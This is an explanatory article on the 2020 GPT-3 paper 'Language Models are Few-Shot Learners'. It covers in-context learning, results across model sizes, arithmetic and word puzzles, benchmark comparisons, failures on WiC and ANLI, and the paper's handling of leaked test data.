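# What the GPT-3 paper "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) claimed and showed

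## What the paper set out to test, and what it meant by "few-shot"

GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any comparable model before it. OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, presented it on 28 May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a paper by Brown, Mann and colleagues. They reported that GPT-3 could often perform a task without special training if its input described the task or contained a few solved examples. They called this few-shot learning and found that it improved as models got larger.

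A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The paper on GPT-3's predecessor, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gives the usual formula, in which the probability of a whole text $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, each given the ones before it:

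$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The model's predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. GPT-3's pre-training covered 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from other web pages, books and English Wikipedia.

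By 2020 the normal way to adapt a pre-trained model to a task such as translation or question answering was fine-tuning, further training on labelled examples of that one task. Researchers compared the results on benchmarks, standard collections of questions with known answers. A benchmark usually has a training set to fit the model on, a development set for trying out settings, and a test set for the final score.

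Fine-tuning gave strong scores, but it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid this partly because large labelled datasets are hard to collect for many useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story, and every new task needs another one. They also worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset picks up accidental regularities in it, so a benchmark score nominally at human level may exaggerate how well the model does the underlying task. Finally, people need far fewer examples, and someone who hears "please tell me if this sentence describes something happy or something sad" can generally start straight away.

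Radford and colleagues at OpenAI had tested GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in much the same way in 2019, without fine-tuning. They reasoned that a general system has to model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, and that the task can be given as text. Web pages also contain unplanned demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a French sentence and then gives it in English, so a model might learn to translate by getting better at predicting pages like that.

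GPT-2's results were mostly weak. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, it got 4.1% right, while systems that could look things up in documents got 30 to 50%. On English-to-French translation it scored 5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation, out of 100), slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It did best on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, where its score of 55 F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) matched or beat three of four baseline systems. A year later, the best published score was more than 35 points higher. Radford and colleagues called all these tests "zero-shot", although they had put example pairs into the input for translation and Natural Questions. In the conference version of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues point this out and say that "one-shot" or "few-shot" would describe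 such cases better.

Brown and colleagues tried again because models of this type were getting much larger. The largest had grown from 100 million to 17 billion parameters in about two years, and there was evidence that prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, falls smoothly as models grow. They thought it "plausible that in-context learning abilities might show similarly strong gains with scale". To find out, they trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each and gave them all the same tests. Each model could take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, a limit called the context window.

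### The four settings

The authors distinguish four ways of getting a model to do a task:

- **Fine-tuning** changes the weights by training on a labelled dataset for the task. The authors left this for future work.
- **Few-shot** means that the input contains K demonstrations, i.e. solved examples, followed by one unsolved example for the model to complete. The weights stay as they are. K is typically 10 to 100, because that is how many examples fit in the context window.
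- **One-shot** is the same with a single demonstration, plus a description of the task in ordinary language.
- **Zero-shot** has the description and no demonstrations.

The paper illustrates these with a toy translation task, and Lapata, in *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, writes out the prompts. The zero-shot prompt is:

```
Translate English to French:
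cheese =>
```

The one-shot prompt adds a demonstration:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

And the few-shot prompt has several:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
plush giraffe => girafe peluche
cheese =>
```

The model continues from the last arrow, ideally with "fromage". Unlike this example, the one-shot and few-shot prompts in the actual translation tests had no instruction. Brown and colleagues wrote each example as a sentence, an equals sign and its translation, and the few-shot prompt had 64 such pairs. Only the zero-shot prompt asked in words for a translation.

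The authors define the few-shot setting in prose, but it is easy to put in symbols. Let $d$ be the description (which may be empty), $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)$ the demonstrations, $x$ the new question, $y$ a possible answer, and $\theta$ the weights as pre-training left them. The model then computes

$$P_\theta(y \mid d, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_K, y_K, x)$$

Setting $K = 0$ gives zero-shot and $K = 1$ gives one-shot. The weights $\theta$ are the same for every task and every $K$, whereas fine-tuning produces a new set of weights for each task.

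Brown and colleagues treat the settings more as different problems than as rival methods. Zero-shot is the most convenient, but they call it "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash might not know what to put in it. One-shot is closest to how people brief workers on crowdsourcing sites such as Mechanical Turk. Brown and colleagues consider one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, the fairest comparison with human performance, though they highlight their few-shot results most.

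### The outer loop and the inner loop

The authors call the overall scheme meta-learning, and describe it as one loop inside another.

The outer loop is pre-training. The model predicts a token, then the training algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights. This repeats for 300 billion tokens. Some passages, such as a list of words with their translations, repeat the same small task several times. A model predicts the later items in such a list better if it can infer the task from the earlier ones, so pre-training favours weights that make this possible, even though nobody set translation as a goal.

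The inner loop happens within a single input, after pre-training has finished and the weights no longer change. As the model processes the prompt, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token, and these depend on the tokens before it. When the model reaches "cheese =>", the activations carry information from the lines about the otter and the peppermint, which makes a French word more probable. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" calls this inner loop "in-context learning".

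GPT-3 therefore keeps nothing from the demonstrations once the prompt ends. They affect the activations for that one input, and the weights stay the same for the next one. For most of the tasks in SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tests, Brown and colleagues drew a new set of 32 demonstrations for every question, so GPT-3 was no better prepared for the hundredth question than for the first. The paper's "learning curves" plot accuracy against the number of demonstrations in the input, not improvement over time.

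Elsewhere in machine learning, "few-shot learning" usually involves a different procedure. Researchers might assemble many small labelled tasks, train a system to adapt quickly to tasks of that kind, and then test it on a new one. In MAML, a well-known method from 2017, the system adapts by changing its weights using the few examples available. Brown and colleagues note that both approaches learn from a broad range of tasks and then adapt rapidly to another. But GPT-3's training tasks are implicit in its pre-training text, and it adapts through its activations without changing its weights. The most similar method they name is RL2, a reinforcement learning method that also adapts through activations.

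### Learning a task or recognising it

A model that completes the prompt above must have learned the French vocabulary in pre-training, because three word pairs are too few to teach it. The demonstrations can only have indicated what to do with that vocabulary. Their role is less obvious when the task is made up. A footnote to the introduction describes the paper's terms as "intended to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch when it processes the prompt or "simply recognizes patterns seen during training". The paper's use of "meta-learning" covers both.

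They return to this in Section 5, on limitations, and describe a spectrum. At one end, the training text contained demonstrations of exactly the same kind as the test. Next, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, then adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. They expect where GPT-3 falls on the spectrum to vary by task. In their view, translation clearly has to be learned in pre-training, while unscrambling words and defining nonsense words seem especially likely to be learned at test time. They do not settle the question, and add that it is not even clear what humans learn from scratch.

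The LAMBADA benchmark shows how demonstrations can help without teaching much of a skill. It asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the sentence should end after exactly one word, so a language model spreads its probability over continuations that make sense but count as wrong. GPT-3 did much better when given several fill-in-the-blank demonstrations, which convey the rule. With only one, it did worse than with none. The authors suggest this may be because models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

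The wording is less neutral elsewhere in the paper. The title calls language models "learners", and according to one caption, the larger models' steeper curves demonstrate improved ability "to learn a task from contextual information". A reader who skipped the footnote could reasonably assume the stronger meaning. Other researchers later ran experiments on the question.

### Scoring, and the "true few-shot" objection

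For each test question, the authors drew K demonstrations at random from the benchmark's training set and placed them before the question. LAMBADA and StoryCloze (a test of choosing story endings) had no training set, so the demonstrations came from their development sets.

On multiple-choice questions GPT-3 did not have to write anything. The authors compared the probabilities it gave to the available options, usually per token, so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. On three benchmarks (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE) they used a ratio instead:

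$$\frac{P(\text{option} \mid \text{question and demonstrations})}{P(\text{option} \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

The denominator corrects for answers that are common phrases regardless of the question. The authors chose this rule because it gave better results on the development set. For benchmarks that required free-text answers, GPT-3 generated the text and the authors scored it by F1, BLEU or exact match, whichever was standard for that benchmark.

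In Brown and colleagues' results table, the number of demonstrations, K, ranges from 5 on two benchmarks with questions about a passage to 100 on the word puzzles. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so when a benchmark had separate development and test sets, the researchers tried a few values of K on the development set and used the best one on the test set.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected to choices of this sort. Someone who has only a few labelled examples must also use them to choose the prompt's wording and make every other decision, and they call only this situation "true few-shot learning". They use "tuned few-shot learning" for work that makes these decisions with a large development set, and cite the GPT-3 paper as an example. They argue that anyone with that many labelled examples could train on them, so tuned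 few-shot learning should be compared with a conventionally trained system that has the same total amount of data.

Perez and colleagues also measured how much accuracy drops without held-out data. They tested nine models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on LAMA, a benchmark of facts such as people's birthplaces, with about a dozen alternative wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact. Each model got five demonstrations. They then chose a wording using only those five, for instance by holding out each one in turn and checking how well the model predicted it from the other four. The wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best wording, the one a researcher with plenty of held-out data would pick. For the largest model, holding out one demonstration at a time found the best wording only 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess.

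The label "tuned" seems fair for the GPT-3 paper. Besides tuning K and the scoring rule, Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, none of which worked well, on WiC, a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. But subtracting 5 to 7 points from their results would be a mistake, because that figure comes from choosing among a dozen wordings on a fact-retrieval benchmark, and choosing among a few values of K may well matter less. GPT-3 averaged 73.2 on SuperGLUE's development set and 71.8 on its hidden test set, which is also some evidence that they did not badly overfit their development sets. This does not fully answer the objection, because a prompt chosen with plenty of labelled data will keep much of its advantage on new questions.

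The objection is strongest against the practical promise that somebody with only 32 examples could expect scores like these. That person would also have to use the same 32 examples throughout, whether they worked well or badly, while the paper's tests drew new demonstrations for most questions and so averaged over good and bad sets. The objection matters less for the comparison between model sizes, since the paper lists one K per task for all eight models. Perez and colleagues found that good wordings carry over reasonably well between models of similar size, but a prompt that suits the largest model may still suit a very small one less well.

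## What the eight models scored, and where GPT-3 failed

Brown and colleagues gave the eight models nearly the same design, so size is the main difference between them. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, has 12 layers (successive stages of calculation), and GPT-3, the largest, has 96. Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, about 1,400 times as many as the smallest model.

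### Smooth loss, uneven scores

The most regular result concerns prediction loss. On a text of $n$ tokens that the model did not train on, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The authors plotted loss against compute $C$, the number of operations spent on training, and added six tiny models with as few as 100,000 parameters. When training uses its compute efficiently, the loss closely follows a power law:

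$$L(C) \approx a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-b}$. Earlier research had found this pattern, and the new models followed it for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

The authors write that lower loss leads to "consistent performance gains across a broad spectrum of natural language tasks". That is right as a general tendency, but the paper's appendix lists every score, and the scores are much less regular than the loss. Here are three tests, in per cent correct:

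| Parameters | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot | Removing symbols, few-shot | Three-digit addition, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 350 million | 7.6 | 16.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 760 million | 14.0 | 26.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 32.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 31.3 | 42.3 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 38.7 | 51.6 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 57.5 | 27.3 | 8.4 |
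| 175 billion | 64.3 | 71.2 | 67.2 | 80.4 |

TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, which the models had to answer from memory. Few-shot accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 7% for the smallest model to 71% for the largest. In the symbol test, the models had to turn a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession". Between the second-largest model and the largest, accuracy rose from 27% to 67% on this test and from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition.

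Those two curves look like sudden leaps, and researchers later argued over whether such leaps are real. The paper's results can't settle this because there is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. That last step in size is about 13-fold, while every other step is less than 3-fold, and the scores at its two ends would fit either a steady climb or an abrupt jump.

Some jumps also disappear when the prompt changes. In zero-shot translation from French to English, the score is 3.1 BLEU at 1.3 billion parameters and 20.6 at 2.7 billion, then falls to 15.1 at 6.7 billion. With one example pair in the prompt, the 350-million-parameter model already scores 15.9, and scores mostly rise gradually with model size after that. The small models could evidently translate some French, but needed an example in the prompt to do it.

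On other tests, scores fluctuate or even fall as the models get larger. Zero-shot accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, drops from 66.2% at 13 billion parameters to 60.5% at 175 billion. Some of this variation is noise. CB, one of the SuperGLUE tests, has only 56 development questions, so a single answer changes the accuracy by almost 2 percentage points.

A graph near the start of the paper shows average accuracy over 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot accuracy improves steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy improves faster. The authors warn against treating the average as "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself", and the scores in the appendix support the warning. The appendix lists 41 tests scored by accuracy, including 15 arithmetic and word puzzles that the authors made up. Between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, few-shot scores rose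 by an average of about 28 points on these puzzles, but about 6 points on the other 26 tests. So the puzzles probably account for much of the steep rise at the end of the graph.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also notes that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grows with model size, and suggests that larger models are better at in-context learning. On the symbol test, the gap grows from 26 points at 13 billion parameters to 59 at 175 billion. But on TriviaQA it shrinks from 15.7 points to 6.9 over the same step, because GPT-3 already does so well without demonstrations. Demonstrations also help small models, raising the 760-million-parameter model's TriviaQA score from 14.0% to 26.5%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a text continues, demonstrations make almost no difference at any size.

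The gap in points is only a rough measure of in-context learning, because a model that cannot add will gain nothing from examples of addition, even if it recognizes the task from them.

### Arithmetic and scrambled words

Brown and colleagues devised these tests to see whether GPT-3 could perform tasks it was unlikely to have seen in training. For arithmetic, they generated ten sets of 2,000 random problems, in the form "What is 98 plus 45?", and accepted only exact answers. With 50 demonstrations, GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition and 98.9% on two-digit subtraction. It got 80.4% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, but its accuracy on both operations fell to about 26% with four digits and just under 10% with five. It solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications.

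To check whether GPT-3 had memorised sums from the web, the authors searched the training text for their three-digit problems in two common formats. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and concluded that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table".

The search makes wholesale copying unlikely, although it would have missed sums laid out in columns. The carrying mistakes look like failed calculation, but the authors don't report how many there were. GPT-3 had not learned addition in general. If it made independent errors at a constant rate per digit, 80% accuracy on three-digit sums would imply about 75% on four-digit ones, but its actual accuracy was 25.5%.

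The word tests used 10,000 common words each and 100 demonstrations. GPT-3's few-shot scores were:

- 67.2% on removing inserted symbols
- 39.7% on anagrams that keep the first two and last two letters in place ("opoepnnt" for "opponent")
- 37.9% on words with their letters rotated ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably")
- 15.1% on anagrams that keep only the first and last letters in place ("criroptuon" for "corruption")
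- 0.4% on reversed words ("stcejbo" for "objects").

GPT-3 processes text as tokens, most of them longer than one letter, so it must have learned how its tokens are spelled to do any of these letter-manipulation tasks. None of the eight models could reverse the letters in a word.

Without demonstrations, GPT-3 scored below 9% on all five types of puzzle. Because of these low scores, and because such puzzles are unlikely to appear in web text, the authors infer that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", though they say they cannot be certain the training text contained none.

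This inference is weaker than it seems because of the prompts. In the paper's examples, all five puzzles come with the same instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word. This is misleading for "r e!c.i p r o c.a/l", where the letters are already in the right order. GPT-3 may have failed zero-shot because the instruction did not identify the puzzle. In that case, the demonstrations partly served to identify it and did not have to teach the whole skill.

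### Comparison with the best systems of the time

Most of the record scores in 2020 belonged to fine-tuned systems. GPT-3 beat a few of them and fell well short of most:

| Benchmark | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (conversational questions on a passage) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
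| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tests) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue about a text) | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE, high school (English exams) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 36.5 | 89.1 |

The TriviaQA result is probably the most impressive, because the previous record-holder could search 21 million documents while GPT-3 had only its weights. On Natural Questions, however, GPT-3 also lost to a fine-tuned system that scored 36.6% without looking anything up. Some LAMBADA and PIQA material had leaked into the training text.

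On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to outscore BERT-Large, a 2018 model that had been the usual baseline. BERT-Large had 125,000 labelled examples to train on, so GPT-3 needed far less labelled data, but it is about 500 times larger. It still finished 17 points behind the best fine-tuned system.

GPT-3's translation scores depended on the direction. From French into English, it scored 39.2 BLEU, above the best supervised result the authors could find (35.0), though they doubted this was the true record. From English into French, it scored 32.6, below the best supervised result of 45.6. About 93% of the words in its training text were English.

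### The news-article test

The authors also tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com. For each, they showed every model three real articles as demonstrations and had it write an article of about 200 words. For each model, around 80 people in the United States judged 25 articles, roughly half of them real, on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine".

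Excluding "I don't know" answers, readers correctly judged whether a person or a model had written an article 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3 (95% confidence interval 49 to 54%). Guessing would give 50%. Readers were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model, so they were paying attention. In a smaller experiment with articles of about 500 words, accuracy for GPT-3 was also 52%.

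The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so the test measured whether the articles sounded like news. GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the headline and subtitle, and "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists factual errors among the signs that could reveal that a model wrote an article.

### Where GPT-3 failed

Brown and colleagues single out two benchmarks, ANLI and WiC, on which GPT-3 did little better than chance. Both involve comparing two pieces of text.

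In ANLI, a model reads a passage and a statement, and must decide whether the passage makes the statement true, false or neither. One passage gives the location and owner of the Gold Coast casino near Las Vegas. The statement is "The Gold Coast is a budget-friendly casino", and the right answer is "neither", because the passage does not mention prices. As *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) explains, ANLI's creators wrote the questions with a model in the loop to make them hard for models. They did this in three rounds.

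With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. GPT-3 got 36.8% on round 1, 34.0% on round 2 and 40.2% on round 3, all with 50 demonstrations. The smaller models stayed around chance on every round. The authors say that on round 3 GPT-3 "closes almost half the gap" between chance and the best earlier score, which was 48.3%. The arithmetic is right:

$$\frac{40.2 - 33.3}{48.3 - 33.3} = \frac{6.9}{15.0} = 46\%$$

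But the fraction is large mainly because the best system also did badly. By the same calculation, GPT-3 closed 9% of the gap on round 1 and 4% on round 2. The authors estimate a standard deviation of 1.2 points for round 3, so the 6.9 points are unlikely to be luck. They call the result "signs of life", which seems about right. With one demonstration, GPT-3 got only 35.1%.

WiC tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The paper's example pairs "An outfitter provided everything needed for the safari" with a sentence about a man who goes to a specialist outfitter for boots. The expected answer is "no", because the first outfitter equips expeditions and the second is a shop.

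GPT-3 got 49.4% on the test set, where chance is 50%. It got 55.3% on the development set, but that is little evidence that it could do the task. The development set has 638 questions, so the score has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and a second run with different demonstrations got 51.4%. The 350-million-parameter model got 55.0%.

The zero-shot result is even odder, because all eight models scored 0%. Always answering "yes" would get about half the questions right, and a model would need to know the answers to get every one wrong. This looks like a problem with the scoring or the answer format, but the paper does not explain it.

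GPT-3 was also weak on several reading tests. RACE uses multiple-choice questions from English exams, and GPT-3 scored 46.8% on the high-school part, only slightly more than the 45.5% it scored with no demonstrations. On QuAC it scored 13 points below an early baseline. DROP asks questions that require some arithmetic, such as how many years a missionary spent in New France if he arrived in 1625 and left in 1629. GPT-3 scored 36.5 on DROP, although it could do two-digit subtraction almost perfectly when given the two numbers. That score still beat the fine-tuned BERT baseline from the original DROP paper.

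### Was reading in one direction to blame?

The paper offers a possible explanation for GPT-3's weak results on WiC, ANLI, RACE and QuAC. GPT-3 reads in one direction, so its activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. When it reaches the second sentence of a WiC question, it has already processed "outfitter" in the first and cannot revise those activations. Later tokens can still use information from earlier ones, so the comparison is possible but perhaps harder.

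Bidirectional models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. BERT-Large got 69.6% on WiC, but it had also been fine-tuned for the task, so the score is not a measure of how much bidirectionality alone helps. Brown and colleagues did not train any bidirectional models, but suggested building one at GPT-3's scale.

Later results are evidence against the idea that one-directional models cannot do WiC. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out that Google's PaLM, also one-directional, scored above chance with one demonstration at 540 billion parameters. Its training took $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about eight times as many as GPT-3's. They also report a significant jump from PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version to the 540-billion one. This comparison is more informative than the one with GPT-3 because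 the two PaLM models are much more alike.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports similar results for another large one-directional model, with 530 billion parameters. The model scored 58.5% on WiC few-shot, but only 51.3% with one demonstration. On round 2 of ANLI it scored 39.6%, compared with GPT-3's 34.0%. Size may not be the only reason it did better than GPT-3, since its WiC prompt labelled the two sentences "Sentence 1" and "Sentence 2" and GPT-3's did not. A fine-tuned system still scored much higher on WiC, at 77.9%.

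A one-directional model might still be at a disadvantage for its size. Samuel (2024) tested this in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* by comparing DeBERTa, a bidirectional model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the 1.3-billion GPT-3 model. He gave DeBERTa GPT-3's prompts for SuperGLUE, without fine-tuning. Because DeBERTa does not predict text from left to right, he scored each possible answer by hiding each of its tokens in turn, along with the next two, and adding up the log-probabilities that DeBERTa gave to the correct tokens.

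DeBERTa did better than GPT-3 on the two SuperGLUE tests that, like ANLI, involve judging whether one text implies another. With few-shot prompts, it scored 62.2% to GPT-3's 50.9% on RTE, and 75.0% to 69.6% on CB. Both models were near chance on WiC, with 50.8% for DeBERTa and 53.0% for GPT-3. DeBERTa was trained on different text and with more than three times as much compute, so its lead on RTE and CB may not come only from reading text in both directions.

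*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which a bidirectional model and a GPT-2-style one learned functions from examples in their input about equally well, but that task is very different from comparing sentences. The conjecture remains plausible for questions like ANLI's but has little support for WiC, because a bidirectional model failed with the same prompt and much larger one-directional models succeeded.

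## What the authors said about leaked test data and other limits

GPT-3's training text came mostly from the web, which also contains many benchmarks and the texts they draw on. Some of GPT-3's scores could therefore be too high because the model had already read the test material, a problem called contamination. OpenAI had checked GPT-2 for this and often found overlaps of only a few per cent. GPT-3 and its training set were each about 100 times larger, so Brown and colleagues expected contamination to be frequent. But they expected its effects to be modest, because GPT-3 predicted unseen text almost as well as its training text.

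### The filter and the bug

Before training, the authors tried to remove benchmark material from the training text. They searched for any run of 13 words (a 13-gram) that also appeared in a test or development set. They cut each match and a 200-character window around it, which split the document, then discarded any piece shorter than 200 characters. If a document broke into more than ten pieces, they discarded all of it. They ignored runs that matched more than ten training documents, since most were stock phrases or legal boilerplate.

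An earlier version of the filter deleted a whole document after a single match. This was too strict for books, since a book could be deleted because a test set included a Wikipedia article that quoted one line of it. The final filter had a bug and failed on long documents such as books. The authors discovered this only when they analysed the overlaps later, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so they tried to measure how much the remaining overlaps affected the results.

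### Clean and dirty examples

The measurement had three steps:

1. For each benchmark, the authors chose a run length of N words. They set N at the 5th percentile of example length, so that about 95% of the examples had at least N words. They capped N at 13 and, except for the word puzzles, never went below 8, because shorter runs often match by accident.
2. They called an example "dirty" if any run of N words in it also occurred in any training document, ignoring capitals and punctuation. All other examples were "clean".
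3. They scored GPT-3 on the clean examples alone and compared this with its score on the whole benchmark. If the clean score was more than 1 or 2% lower, they suspected that GPT-3 had benefited from seeing the test material.

The search covered the full training corpus, although the models had trained on only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents. GPT-3 had therefore never seen some of the matching texts. Even so, over half the examples were dirty in about a quarter of the benchmarks. These are some of the results:

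| Benchmark | Dirty examples | Score on dirty | Score on clean | Score on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,315 of 7,353 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| DROP | 8,898 of 9,536 | 37.0 | 29.5 | 36.5 |
| Winograd | 164 of 273 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| LAMBADA | 2,209 of 5,153 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| PIQA | 526 of 1,838 | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| TriviaQA | 1,390 of 7,993 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Anagrams (first and last letters fixed) | 327 of 10,000 | 49.8 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

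PIQA, the test of everyday physics, is the most worrying case. GPT-3 scored 82.3% on all the examples and 79.3% on the clean ones, a difference of 3 points. But it scored 89.9% on the dirty examples, which is 10.6 points more than on the clean ones. The two differences are linked by the share of dirty examples, $f$:

$$S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{clean}} = f\,(S_{\text{dirty}} - S_{\text{clean}})$$

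$$3.0 \approx \frac{526}{1838} \times 10.6$$

The 3 points estimate how much contamination raised the overall score, assuming that the dirty examples are otherwise as hard as the clean ones. The 10.6 points are the difference between the two groups, which is much too large to be luck with groups of this size. In their discussion, the authors report only the smaller figure, which is the right one for judging the headline score but will always be small when few examples are dirty. On the anagrams, the groups differ by 36 points, but the overall score changes by just over 1.

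A three-point drop matters for PIQA because the best earlier score was 79.4%, and GPT-3's score on the clean examples would only have tied it. But that comparison may be unfair to GPT-3, since the earlier system might also have done worse on those examples.

Brown and colleagues suspected that the dirty PIQA examples were easier. GPT-3 could not have copied the answers from a published test set, because the test labels were hidden and the test set came out after OpenAI had assembled the training text. The overlap came from web pages that crowdworkers had used when writing the questions. The researchers also found a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller, which had less capacity to memorise and so should have gained less from memorisation. They said they could not rigorously prove this explanation, and marked the PIQA results with an asterisk.

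Test examples flagged as overlapping with the training data can be easier than the rest even if no answers leaked. In the anagram test, many of the flagged examples were trivial puzzles such as "kayak = kayak", so removing them made the test harder.

### The other suspect benchmarks

Winograd tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone does not settle it. The authors write that they flagged 45% of its examples, but their table lists 164 of 273 (60%), and they do not explain the mismatch. When they inspected the matches by hand, they found that 132 of the questions were in the training text, in a different format. The score on the 109 clean questions was only 2.4 points below the full score, and with so few questions that gap could easily be chance. The paper marks the Winograd result with an asterisk too.

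LAMBADA also had substantial genuine contamination, but GPT-3's scores on the clean subset and the full dataset differed by less than half a point. The fill-in-the-blank format ruled out the simplest kind of memorisation, since the passages did not appear in that form on the web.

For QuAC and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, the check was nearly useless. QuAC had only 38 clean examples, and GPT-3 did almost 10 points better on them than on the full set. On DROP's clean examples, it did 7 points worse than on the full set. In every match the authors inspected, the training text contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. GPT-3 gets the passage in its prompt, so having read it before is a small advantage at most. The authors think the clean DROP examples probably differ from the rest in other ways.

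The authors had planned to report results on the Children's Book Test and four language-modelling tests based on Wikipedia, but dropped them because the training text contained almost all of their content. They also left out the One Billion Word benchmark. Their main test of pure text prediction was the Penn Tree Bank, which predates the modern internet.

The authors found no sign that benchmarks with more contamination had larger drops in score on the clean examples. They concluded that either their method had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. Their main caveat was that the clean examples might differ in difficulty from the contaminated ones, and if they were easier, this could hide a benefit from memorisation. They thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel out on so many benchmarks, and the small models showed similar shifts in score.

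That is a good argument that copied text did not cause large, widespread inflation of the scores. By this test, GPT-3's record result on TriviaQA does not appear inflated, since the model did slightly better on the clean questions. But the argument holds only if the examples labeled clean were in fact absent from the training data.

### What later researchers found about word matching

Test questions can leak into training data in different words. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite the questions of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the rewritten questions, its accuracy on the originals rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4. A search for shared 10-grams caught none of the rewritten questions in the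 three subjects they checked. The experiment shows that word matching can miss serious contamination. But the model went through the rewritten test 16 times, far more exposure than a stray web page would give, so the result is weak evidence of how much GPT-3 gained from rephrased questions.

Results also depend on the matching rule. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four kinds of rule on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Like Brown and colleagues, they subtracted the clean score from the full score to estimate the benefit of contamination. For the largest Llama 1 model on PIQA, the estimate under one rule was never more than about 4 points when matches had to be at least 10 tokens long. Lowering the minimum to 8 tokens raised the share of flagged examples from 33.8% to 67.9% and increased the estimated benefit. Under the best rule for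 PIQA, the estimate was at least 10 points.

Singh and colleagues conclude that checks like GPT-3's were probably too strict about what counted as a match, and so missed examples that helped the model. GPT-3's rule was stricter than it looks because it counted words, and eight words usually make more than eight tokens. Brown and colleagues had worried about the opposite error, flagging too much. Both errors can occur in the same check. Flagging harmless matches leaves few clean examples and a noisy score, as with QuAC. Missed leaks raise the score on the supposedly clean examples, which makes contamination look less important.

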